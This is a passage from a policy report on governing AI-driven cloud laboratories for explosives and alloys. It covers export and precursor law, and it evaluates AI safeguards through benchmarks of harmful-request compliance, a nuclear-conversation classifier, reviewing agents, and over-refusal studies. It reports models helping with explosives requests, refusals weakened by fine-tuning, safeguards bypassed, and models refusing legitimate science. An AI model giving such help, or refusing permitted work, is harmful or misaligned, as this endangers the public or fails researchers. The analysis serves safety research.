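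Records may be even more valuable for materials than for DNA. A year of alloy experiments could reveal a steady move toward a controlled use even if each one looked routine. Peresson and Stadler recommend looking at patterns in orders, users and timing as well as individual sequences. A materials laboratory could do the same if it linked each sample's ingredients, processing and results to a named customer and the person who approved the work. Keeping these records for eight years, as the US policy requires of DNA suppliers, would help investigators reconstruct a project whose significance only became clear later. Complete records would also attract the intruders discussed in the previous section, so a laboratory would have to protect them as carefully as the hazard list.

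## Which existing laws already apply?

Many laws already cover explosives, propellants and military alloys, but lawmakers wrote hardly any of them with self-driving laboratories in mind. Governments control the export of listed goods and information, the manufacture and storage of explosives, and the sale of some precursors. A laboratory must obey these rules whether a chemist or an AI agent picks the experiments. The rules are easiest to apply when someone ships, stores or buys a physical material, and hardest when a customer abroad only sends instructions and receives data.

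### Export control lists

A control list is an official list of goods, software and technology whose transfer needs a licence. Munitions lists cover military items and have a separate category for explosives and propellants. Dual-use lists cover items with both civilian and military uses, including some high-performance metals and the equipment for working them. In the United States, the State Department runs the munitions list and the Commerce Department runs the main dual-use list.

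National lists largely follow those of four groups of supplier countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and related dual-use goods. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers propellants, their ingredients and structural materials for missiles. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists certain high-strength metals and also some high explosives, because nuclear weapons contain conventional explosives. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, so it matters least for the materials discussed here.

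None of these groups is based on a treaty, and their lists bind a company only through national law. The European Union combines the groups' dual-use lists into one. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) note in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* that many countries outside the Australia Group have adopted the EU list or used it as a template. But each government still decides licence applications itself, so two countries with identical lists may treat the same customer differently.

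An exporter usually determines whether a physical item needs a licence by comparing its specifications with the figures on the control list. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) explains that this is often much harder for information, and that most licensing authorities' workloads have grown faster than their staff. South Korea uses an AI system to do an initial classification of large numbers of items for nuclear reactors. Such a system would be less helpful with an alloy that nobody has measured yet.

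Governments also have catch-all controls, which can require a licence for items that are not on any control list. In the EU, these apply if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or missiles that could deliver them. They can also apply to military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Catch-all controls are the main legal way to cover new materials, but they depend on somebody knowing what the customer intends. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that a start-up with a small compliance staff would spot a customer who was hiding their intentions.

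### Making and storing explosives

Explosives laws apply even when nothing is exported. In the United States, a business that makes explosives needs a federal licence, even if only for its own use. Anyone who stores them must follow rules on the building and its distance from other people. The EU and the United Kingdom have comparable systems for civilian explosives, and armed forces usually work under separate rules.

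These laws cover new substances fairly well. The US government publishes a list of explosive materials every year, but an unlisted substance, including one a laboratory has just invented, still counts as explosive if it meets the general legal definition.

Explosives licensing laws are less suited to remote customers. US licensing includes background checks on the people who run the business and on employees who handle explosives. A customer who directs the work from another country might never face such a check, unless a court decided that commanding the robot amounted to possessing the explosive. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, also exempt small laboratory quantities from part of the licensing system. This exemption is sensible as a safety rule, but it covers the stage of research in which self-driving laboratories are most useful.

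There is no equivalent for alloys. A company generally needs no special licence to melt a strong metal in its own country.

### Buying precursors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, which covers chemicals that people could misuse to make explosives, is the closest existing law to a screening law for energetic materials. It bans the public from buying, possessing or using "restricted" precursors above set concentrations. An EU country may license exceptions after considering the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a safer alternative would do.

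Businesses can still buy restricted precursors for their work. The supplier must ask for proof of identity, the company's details and the intended use, then judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. The supplier doesn't have to repeat the check for similar orders within a year. It must keep the information for 18 months, compared with eight years for DNA orders under the new US policy.

Suppliers must report suspicious orders within 24 hours and may refuse them. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use or who orders unusual quantities or combinations. The reporting duty also covers a second group of precursors that the public may buy freely. Online marketplaces must also look for suspicious orders.

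Suppose a cloud laboratory in the EU buys a restricted precursor and its robots use it in a customer's experiment. The supplier has to check the laboratory, which is a genuine business with a plausible need. But the regulation does not explicitly require the laboratory to check its own customer, because the laboratory does not hand over the chemical. A private individual who ordered the experiment might be breaking the ban on use by the public, since EU chemicals law defines "use" broadly. No court appears to have decided the point.

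The warning signs would also be less informative because the laboratory may routinely buy small amounts of many chemicals for dozens of customers. An odd combination on one invoice could come from several unrelated projects.

The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025) promised a proposal for a revised regulation in 2026. According to *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff* ("Rules against homemade explosives") by Europalov, a Norwegian tracker of EU law, the revision might also cover other high-risk chemicals that attackers could use. The Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026) shows that it was still reviewing the regulation in February 2026, and it does not appear to have published a proposal since. A revision would be a good opportunity to settle how the rules apply to laboratories that use precursors on a customer's behalf.

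### Chemical facility security in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards are no longer in force. From 2007, this Department of Homeland Security programme required high-risk sites to report listed chemicals, follow a security plan and accept inspections, but Congress let its legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, confirms in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it can no longer enforce these requirements. It offers voluntary help instead.

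The programme had not returned by September 2026, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. Sites now manage their own risks. Company representatives and agency officials told GAO that the most serious loss was the vetting of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot check themselves. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but the department disagreed. The agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

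*Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) quotes a summary of the administration's 2026 budget proposal that links a $40 million cut to the programme's expiry. The summary also mentions a delay to separate rules on handling a common explosives precursor.

The lapse probably matters more for chemical suppliers than for self-driving laboratories. The old duties applied to sites holding listed chemicals above certain quantities, and many automated laboratories hold too little to qualify. But laboratories get their stock from larger sites, where an insider could steal chemicals directly. Other American laws, including the explosives licensing rules, still apply to the chemicals.

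### Why the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves out conventional explosives

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans weapons that poison people. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its "chemical action on life processes". Explosives used as weapons harm people mainly through blast, heat and flying fragments, although many are also poisonous if swallowed or inhaled.

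The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly permits military uses of chemicals that do not depend on their toxic properties. Countries would not have agreed to a treaty that banned explosives and propellants, because every army relies on them for almost all its ammunition. Similarly, the inspection rules require countries to declare many plants that make organic chemicals, but not sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

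Unlike most control lists, the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including one that nobody has made before. Its own lists mainly determine what governments must declare and inspect. If someone synthesized a new structure from the drug-design experiment described earlier and intended it as a poison, the convention would apply immediately. No comparable treaty covers a new explosive or missile alloy, so its status depends on national law.

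### Technical data and remote services

Export law covers information as well as goods. The Australia Group's lists define "technology" as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether provided as technical data or as help from an expert. The other groups use similar definitions. An email containing a controlled manufacturing process can therefore need an export licence.

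The experimental cycle produces such information constantly. Brockmann and colleagues examined a cloud laboratory step by step and found possible transfers of technical data at every stage, from the customer's first instructions to the final report. Their paper concerns chemical and biological weapons, but its reasoning also applies to materials because the definitions are so similar.

They think most results would be early-stage research and could fall under the exemption for basic science. This is less convincing for materials, because the EU list defines basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", and a self-driving laboratory usually has such an aim in the form of a numerical target. A search for the composition with the greatest strength at a given temperature looks much more like applied research, even if no product is likely for ten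 years.

Another limit may exempt more of the data. Most dual-use lists control information only if it is "required" for the listed item, meaning specifically responsible for the controlled level of performance. Results from a poor alloy would not normally be controlled. A campaign could therefore begin with uncontrolled data and produce controlled data once one sample performed unusually well. Many cloud laboratories show customers their results almost immediately, so the information might be abroad before anyone had classified it.

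Cloud laboratory customers typically use the provider's software through a website without receiving a copy. Brockmann and colleagues report that governments disagree about whether making controlled software available in this way is an export. They think automated laboratory work does not clearly meet the definition of technical assistance, although advice from the laboratory's staff on designing an experiment might meet it.

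The US Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing services as exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to let the department regulate remote access. The debate has mostly concerned Chinese companies renting advanced AI chips, but the House bill is broader. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection. That could plausibly include remote use of a controlled furnace or measuring instrument.

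The new power in the Remote Access Security Act would apply only after a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. The Senate's version focuses on cloud infrastructure, and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that it defines the term too narrowly. A self-driving laboratory might fall outside that definition. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation as still moving through Congress at the end of July.

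US law is stricter about military items than about dual-use ones. Helping a foreign customer design, develop or test something on the munitions list is a "defense service", which generally needs State Department approval even if no sample leaves the building. A US cloud laboratory that tested a listed propellant for a foreign company would probably need permission today. The gap in US law on remote services therefore mainly affects dual-use alloys.

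### One project in four countries

Suppose a company in country A wants a more heat-resistant alloy for power-station turbines. It hires an AI agent from a provider in country B. The agent sends experiments to a cloud laboratory in country C, which stores the results on a server in country D. Everyone is honest, and the company plans to sell turbines only to electricity suppliers.

The table assumes that the four countries have similar export laws.

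| Step | Possible export | Likely exporter | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company describes its current alloy to the agent | Technical data, A to B | The company | Whether the description includes controlled information |
| The company ships metal powder to the laboratory | Goods, A to C | The company | Little, if the powder is a standard product |
| The agent sends the laboratory a plan | Technical data, B to C | The AI provider or the company | Who decided to send it |
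| The laboratory stores its results | Technical data, C to D | The laboratory | Whether storage alone counts |
| The company and the agent read the results | Technical data, C or D to A and B | The laboratory, perhaps with the company | Whether the export happens when the laboratory grants access or when someone uses it |
| The laboratory returns the best samples | Goods, C to A | The laboratory | Whether the new alloy meets a description on a control list |

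Existing laws are easy to apply to the shipments. Each has a sender, a recipient and a customs declaration, and the company can ask a metallurgist to classify the powder before it leaves. The returned samples are harder to classify, but by then the laboratory has measurements to compare with the control list.

Storing the data in D does not necessarily make the server's owner there responsible for it, since the owner may have no idea what the files contain. Some countries also exempt storage under certain conditions. American rules, for example, exclude some unclassified data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient. If those conditions are met, the storage in D may matter little legally, although D's police could still demand the records.

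The AI provider in B is easier to overlook. The agent has to read the last result to choose the next experiment, so if the model runs on computers in B, the laboratory is sending data there as well as to the company in A. A licence that names only the company might not cover this, and the laboratory could then be making an unlicensed export to its customer's software supplier.

The plan is the item whose exporter is hardest to identify. The EU's dual-use law treats anyone who "decides" to transmit controlled technology electronically to a destination outside the Union as an exporter. When the agent sends a plan on its own, no person has decided to send it. The company chose the goal, the AI provider built the agent, and the laboratory agreed to accept the agent's instructions. The company seems the best candidate for exporter if it approved the campaign and could have stopped it. The answer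 might change if the AI provider selected the laboratory or kept control of what the agent sent.

Four licensing authorities could each have jurisdiction over part of the project, and none would automatically see all of it. The laboratory would see the most, but it may have to ask whether the agent and the company are in different countries.

If the company wanted a propellant, the project would be easier to classify but not easier to license. The material would be more likely to appear on a munitions list, the laboratory would have to comply with explosives law in C, and any samples shipped would fall under transport rules for dangerous goods. Because the parties would need many more permits, they would be much more likely to discover a legal problem before they started.

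### New materials, domestic work and published research

Existing control lists already cover some new materials. Many alloy entries specify a level of performance instead of a composition, so they include alloys that nobody has invented yet. Munitions lists name many explosives individually, but some also have an entry for any other explosive that meets a performance threshold. As with screening, the laboratory has to measure a material before it can tell whether these performance-based entries apply.

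Precursor lists are easier to evade because they name particular chemicals. The European Commission's *Commission cracks down on chemical supply behind illegal drugs production* describes criminals in the illegal drug trade turning to "designer precursors", unlisted chemicals with no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees backed a ban on these in November, by 85 votes to four, with safeguards for legitimate research. A similar ban would be harder for explosives because so many of their ingredients have ordinary uses.

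The largest gap for alloys is domestic work. If the customer, AI provider, laboratory and server were all in one country, export law would mostly not apply until someone sent the results abroad. Exceptions include the American rule on sharing controlled information with foreign colleagues. Most dual-use items can also move between EU countries without a licence, so a project spread over four member states might not need one. Governments have some reason to accept this gap, since requiring licences for domestic metallurgy would burden many harmless firms.

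Firearms law shows that governments can regulate domestic digital manufacturing. On December 4, 2026, EU ministers agreed their negotiating position on the Council of the European Union's *Directive on combating firearms trafficking and other firearms-related offences* (2026). The draft treats unauthorised production with 3D printers, metal-milling machines and similar computer-operated systems as illicit manufacturing, and calls blueprints an "essential prerequisite" for it. Copying this approach for alloys would risk making ordinary engineering data illegal, because a file describing an alloy, unlike a gun blueprint, usually has no obvious purpose.

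Export controls generally exempt information in the public domain, so a laboratory might need a licence to send a dataset to one foreign customer but not to share it once it is published. Countries differ on whether researchers need permission before they publish controlled information. In 2013, a Dutch court ruled that the virologist Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence to publish research on bird flu. An appeal court later set the ruling aside without settling the main question. The exemption protects ordinary science and is probably appropriate for most published materials data. But self-driving laboratories can produce complete, well-organised datasets, which are more useful to a foreign weapons programme than a typical journal article.

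### Responsibility for an agent's acts

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot hold an export licence or be imprisoned. A person or company must be legally responsible for its actions, but it is unclear under existing law which one. A contract can assign the paperwork to the customer, but the laboratory still has its own duties to the government.

Brockmann and colleagues point out that an automated laboratory logs every action and all its data, which gives investigators plenty of evidence. Proving guilt may be harder, because in many countries a criminal conviction for an export offence requires proof of intent. If a person set only a broad goal and an AI agent chose the experiments, prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone meant to break the law. Intent would be easier to prove if the laboratory's staff had helped a customer avoid a check.

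This problem is real but easy to exaggerate. The US Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and a fine may be enough to make a company supervise its agents. Governments can also warn laboratories about their obligations, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU have published guidance on how companies should organise export compliance. Start-ups that have never thought of themselves as exporters may need this guidance most.

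## Can AI models recognise a dangerous request without blocking ordinary research?

On the evidence so far, AI models can only partly recognise dangerous requests without blocking ordinary research. In a demanding test, the best models of 2025 refused most harmful requests about explosives but answered about one in eight. Hardly anyone has tested whether models recognise sensitive requests about alloys. Because harmful requests are rare, most of what even an accurate check flags will be harmless research, so a laboratory has to plan how to handle flagged requests.

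### Refusals, classifiers and reviewing agents

Refusal training comes after a language model's main training on text. Developers show the model harmful requests with suitable replies, then reward it for replies that follow their rules. A suitable reply may refuse outright or give only safe information, such as how to store a hazardous chemical safely but not how to make it. Refusal training needs no extra software when the model is used, and the model can take the whole conversation into account. However, the training makes refusal more likely without guaranteeing it, and usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model.

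A classifier is a separate AI system that labels requests or replies, much as a spam filter labels email. It typically gives each one a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model, and they can choose whether to block a flagged request, record it or send it to a person.

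A reviewing agent investigates a request before another system acts on it. It may look up a chemical in a hazard database, search the relevant regulations or ask the user a question. These steps make it slower than a classifier, but it can better handle requests whose danger depends on context.

All of these safeguards work best when someone has put the request into words. A statistical planner like the one in the electrolyte search cannot refuse a request. Customers of a cloud laboratory may bring their own AI systems, so the laboratory can't rely on the refusals of a model it did not choose. In *Molecular LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a requirement of the whole system, not just the language model. That seems right for a laboratory, where a mistake in the text can be carried out as a physical experiment.

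### What the companies forbid

The main AI companies all prohibit help with weapons. Jiang, Ma and colleagues, whose safety test appears below, summarised the usage policies of Google, Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, and listed common prohibitions that include instructions for weapons or attacks and help with illegal weapons manufacture. Some companies are more specific. In 2025, Anthropic explicitly added high-yield explosives to the weapons that people may not use Claude to develop, and OpenAI's rules from October of that year covered developing, procuring and using conventional weapons. Companies often revise these policies, so the wording may have changed.

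Such rules fit a request to build a bomb much better than most of the work discussed here. A quarry engineer and an attacker may ask similar questions about an explosive, and whether the request breaks the rules depends on who is asking. A user asking about an alloy would normally have to mention the weapon before any of these prohibitions clearly applied. Someone who asked only for a metal that stays strong at high temperatures would probably break no company's rules, even if the results later needed an export licence.

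### How often models refuse

A published rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The chemistry requests, a sixth of the benchmark, are about explosive devices and are based on substances with the highest official ratings for flammability and instability. Some of the physics requests draw on American weapons-export rules, but the benchmark has no materials science set.

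The main score is the policy violation rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gave help it should have withheld. The table shows selected results. "With reasoning" means the model worked through the problem in text before answering.

| Model | Violations in chemistry | Violations in all six fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5 | 12.2% | 20.4% |
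| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 15.8% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 84.9% |

Most of the 26 models did better in chemistry than overall, and many did worst in pharmacology. This is unsurprising, since bomb-making is one of the oldest subjects of refusal training. Results differed much more between developers than between fields. A user refused by one model in 2025 could have turned to another that answered more than four-fifths of the same requests.

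These rates do not measure how often models help real attackers. Jiang and colleagues left out hazards for which none of three weaker models gave a harmful answer, so the remaining requests are harder than average to handle safely. An answer could also count as a violation without giving a usable procedure. About 37% of the requests across the six fields asked for writing that promoted or assisted misuse, compared with 24% that asked for instructions, and partly wrong answers still counted. GPT-5 scored the answers and agreed with human labels 85% of the time, so small differences between the best models are unreliable. Because every request was harmful, a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

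In a smaller experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested six models specialised for scientific or medical subjects and found that they violated the policy on 59% to 92% of requests overall. ChemDFM, the chemistry model, violated it on 45% of the chemistry requests. Further training on scientific text can weaken the effect of a model's earlier refusal training, so a laboratory that chose a specialist model for its chemistry might lose some protection.

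In the second, they tested "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. The chemistry violation rate barely changed, rising from 75.0% to 77.8% in one model and falling from 67.0% to 65.8% in another. Unlearning worked somewhat better in biology, but both models lost a little general knowledge.

The models in *SoSBench* date from August 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the leading ones, so the scores are out of date. Newer evidence, such as the 2026 chatbot investigation that Meyer reported, is less systematic, but it does not suggest the problem has gone away. Researchers have also bypassed the safeguards of scientific agents.

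### Recognising a hazard takes chemical knowledge

A model may give dangerous help because it doesn't know that a chemical is dangerous. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with more than 30,000 questions about roughly 1,700 chemicals. Some were yes-or-no questions about a chemical's properties or safe use. Others asked the model how to make a substance, and GPT-4o scored the replies for safety and quality.

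On the yes-or-no questions, even GPT-4o, the most advanced model tested, did little better than guessing. Han and colleagues suggest that chemical names are too rare in ordinary training text, and that models split them into fragments with little chemical meaning. They attribute the apparently good score of one small model, Vicuna, to a statistical bias in its guesses. The score they used, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get a "yes"). If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1) = 0.67, even though it can't distinguish true cases from false ones.

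In a smaller trial, GPT-4o gave more accurate answers when it could search the web, but it also ran out of allowed steps more often before finishing. Coscientist refused some requests only after searching. Tools make an agent more capable of harm, but they can also help it work out what a request involves.

*ChemSafetyBench* covers regulated chemicals in general. Explosives are only one of its hazard classes, and it includes no alloys. Its sources include lists of controlled drugs, chemical weapons and materials too dangerous to transport. The models it tested are now at least two years old, and current ones would probably score much better on basic chemical facts. Knowing those facts would still not be enough to assess a new material, whose hazards nobody has recorded.

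### Do reviewing agents do better?

An agent that looks things up before answering should have an advantage over a model that relies on memory. *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduces such an agent, SciGuard, which sits between the user and a set of chemistry programs. For each request, SciGuard retrieves relevant laws and hazard data, selects which programs to run, and uses the results to decide whether to answer, ask for confirmation or refuse.

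One of those programs predicts whether a compound is explosive. SciGuard uses the prediction internally and shows the user only the final reply, which makes it harder to misuse as a search tool.

He and colleagues tested SciGuard on 432 harmful queries and 115 harmless ones. GPT-4 graded the replies for harmlessness from 1 to 5, where 5 meant nothing harmful. GPT-4 on its own scored 4.89, and SciGuard built on GPT-4 scored 5.00. With Mixtral, a weaker model, SciGuard raised the score from 4.63 to 4.91. These gains are small because most models already scored close to the maximum, which suggests the queries were too easy to separate good safeguards from excellent ones. GPT-4 was also grading a system built on itself, although three people checked 60 replies from other systems and mostly agreed with its grades.

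The results on harmless queries are more informative. A dummy system that refused everything scored a perfect 5 for harmlessness but 1 for helpfulness. SciGuard averaged 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4 alone, and none of its replies received the lowest grade, which covered refusals. These scores are decent evidence that a reviewing agent can avoid blocking ordinary chemistry. But 115 questions on common topics are an easy test, and few were probably as ambiguous as a request about a satellite propellant.

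SciGuard's legal knowledge was more uneven. On 70 multiple-choice questions about regulation, SciGuard raised GPT-4's score from 69% to 84%, but on those about export and import controls, the score fell from 91% to 82%. The percentages imply that there were only 11 of these questions, so the fall was from ten correct answers to nine and means very little. These questions are the part of the test closest to alloys, but there are too few of them to show whether an agent could help with export law.

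This kind of review would not slow laboratory work much. He et al. report a delay of one or two seconds for most harmless queries, plus two to five seconds for each outside program used. Physical experiments take far longer, so a laboratory could accept a much slower and more thorough review than a chatbot company could.

SciGuard sits between the user and the chemistry programs and reviews each request. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) spreads its checks across a whole research project. It filters the initial request, monitors the discussion between several AI agents, checks how the agents use simulated laboratory tools and reviews the resulting paper for ethical problems. The researchers also wrote 240 risky research tasks in six fields, including 40 in materials science. This is the only materials science set in the four studies, but it covers the field in general and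 not military alloys in particular.

The main comparison used only 20 tasks, all from biology. SafeScientist refused 18 of them and scored 4.83 out of 5 for safety, compared with 2.45 for each of two earlier AI research systems. But every refusal automatically counted as a 5, so the other two tasks must have averaged about 3.3. SafeScientist scored the same without its request filter, when it refused nothing. The filter therefore raised the score by refusing requests, and there is no sign that it made the accepted research safer. The claim that research quality did not suffer is based on the two papers that remained.

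The improvement of about 35% that Zhu and colleagues report (3.30 compared with 2.45) is a fairer measure because it comes from the version that refused nothing. It suggests that the ethics review and the monitoring of the discussion had some effect of their own.

The results for materials science are harder to interpret because their caption describes every value as a placeholder. That description may be left over from a draft, but it is a good reason not to rely on the figures. A safety agent that joined the group discussion left the average score unchanged at 2.59, while one that worked with the agent writing the final summary raised it to 3.95. If these values are real, they suggest that a check should come late enough to cover the actual plan.

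Monitoring the simulated tools raised the share of safe tool calls from 5.8% to 47.5% under malicious instructions, but only from 43.3% to 50.0% with ordinary users. Even with the monitor, at least half of the calls in each case broke a safety rule, which is too many for a system that controls real equipment. The agents ran on GPT-4o. A current model would probably do better, but a laboratory would still want physical limits that do not depend on the agent's output.

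### A classifier for nuclear questions

The closest precedent for a classifier on weapons-relevant materials comes from nuclear security. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started working with Anthropic, and its staff began a year of red-teaming Claude, or deliberately trying to get dangerous answers out of it. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and was already using it on a limited amount of Claude's traffic.

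The government had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so the two organisations tested the classifier on invented conversations rather than exchanging test data. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300 test prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

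The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, giving an overall error rate of 3.8%. Harmful prompts must therefore have made up about 3.8/5.2 = 73% of the test, leaving around 80 harmless ones if there were 300 in all. No false alarms on 80 prompts is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That uncertainty matters a great deal because almost all real conversations are harmless.

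In real use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing current affairs. Software that summarised several flagged conversations together then correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know that it was running. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that invented ones are not, and that combining tools gave more precise results.

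A government could do something similar for explosives and alloys. This would partly solve the problem of sensitive hazard lists, because officials would decide what the developer needed to know. Explosives look like the easier case, since conversations about weapons usually differ from those about mining or demolition. Screening for alloys might have to cover the customer and destination as well as the wording of the request. The NNSA arrangement also depended on a willing company. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but developers outside the forum would have no obligation to adopt it.

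### When models refuse legitimate science

Over-refusal, when a model refuses a request it should have answered, is easy to overlook because most safety tests contain only harmful requests. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) examines over-refusal from the researcher's side. Noever and McKee did the study partly because Claude would not discuss chemical methods for recycling plastics, on the grounds that the same chemicals might damage the environment.

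One study put 512 scientific questions to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10% and a Mistral model none. The range shows that the developers had drawn the line in very different places, but not which of them was right, because 86% of the questions concerned controlled substances, and some asked about stronger versions of illegal drugs. Even if Claude had refused all of the roughly 70 questions about recycling or industrial chemicals, around 300 of its 374 refusals would still have concerned controlled substances, and many of those may have been correct.

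*Forbidden Science* has no category for explosives or materials, and all four models are out of date. It is mainly useful as a reminder to count both dangerous requests that are answered and legitimate ones that are refused. In *SafeScientist*, for example, half the tasks are designed to come from users with no harmful intent, whose work is merely hazardous or might have bad side effects. If the 20 biology tasks had the same mix, the filter that refused 18 of them must have refused at least eight requests from well-meaning researchers.

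Reports of blocked misuse, such as PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), are evidence that safeguards catch some misuse in practice. Judging how well they work also requires knowing how many harmless users they stopped and how many harmful ones they missed.

Refusing too much can also weaken security. A propellant chemist whose usual model keeps refusing requests may switch to one that answers everything, and the first model's developer can no longer monitor the work. A refusal mid-campaign could also leave samples half-finished or instruments idle overnight, which would give laboratory staff a reason to turn the safeguard off.

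The next table sets out how much of each test concerns the materials discussed here.

| Test | Size | Explosives | Materials science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SoSBench*, Jiang and colleagues | 3,000 harmful requests | About a sixth, including flammable substances | None |
| *ChemSafetyBench*, Han and colleagues | Over 30,000 questions | One of several hazard classes | None |
| SciGuard, He and colleagues | 432 harmful and 115 harmless queries | One of many hazard classes | None |
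| *SafeScientist*, Zhu and colleagues | 240 risky tasks | No separate category | A sixth, covering the field in general |
| *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee | 512 questions | None | None |

A useful test for alloys would need pairs of similar-looking projects, one authorised and the other not, with enough background for a reviewer to tell them apart. A model that saw only the wording of the request could do no better than chance on such pairs, which would be worth demonstrating to anyone who planned to rely on refusals.

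### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a cloud laboratory receives 100,000 requests a year, 10 of them harmful. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a business whose customers are nearly all honest. An automatic check that caught 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would be performing respectably. It would still raise about 1,000 false alarms (0.01 × 99,990) and only 9 true ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

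In general, if a fraction p of requests is harmful, the check catches a fraction d of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then the share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Here p is 0.0001, so the second term in the denominator, which represents false alarms, is far larger than the first. Catching all 10 harmful requests would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

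If the check refused every flagged request, the laboratory would block about 1,000 legitimate experiments to stop 9 harmful ones. Pausing flagged requests for expert review would delay the legitimate experiments instead of blocking them. Suppose the expert confirms 90% of the harmful requests that reach the review and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 8 harmful and 10 harmless requests would remain, so nearly half of the confirmed requests would be harmful. With only about 18 requests left, the laboratory could telephone each customer.

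The table compares this with letting either check raise the alarm, which is how Zhu and colleagues combined the two filters in SafeScientist. The figures are averages, calculated on the assumption that the two checks make mistakes independently.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All requests | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| A single check raises the alarm | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
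| Either of two checks raises the alarm | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| A second review confirms the alarm | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

Flagging a request when either check raises an alarm catches nearly every harmful request but doubles the false alarms. Adding a second review removes almost all the false alarms, but the number of harmful requests that get through rises from one to about two. A laboratory with enough experts could combine the approaches, using two automatic checks followed by an expert review.

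The workload is manageable at this scale. A thousand alarms a year is about four per working day, and at half an hour each they would take roughly 500 hours, less than a third of a full-time job. A company with a hundred times as many requests would need a department of reviewers, but it could save time by reviewing projects instead of single requests, because false alarms would tend to cluster within projects. One supplier to the mining industry might set off hundreds of false alarms, and an expert could clear most of them quickly after examining its project once.

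The second review helps much less if it repeats the mistakes of the first. The same words may trigger false alarms in two language models trained on similar text. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 200 would remain and only 4% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The reviewer therefore needs information that the first check did not have, such as the results of customer screening or the history of the project. A second review also cannot recover the harmful request that the first check missed. To find such requests, the laboratory would also have to inspect a random sample of unflagged requests.

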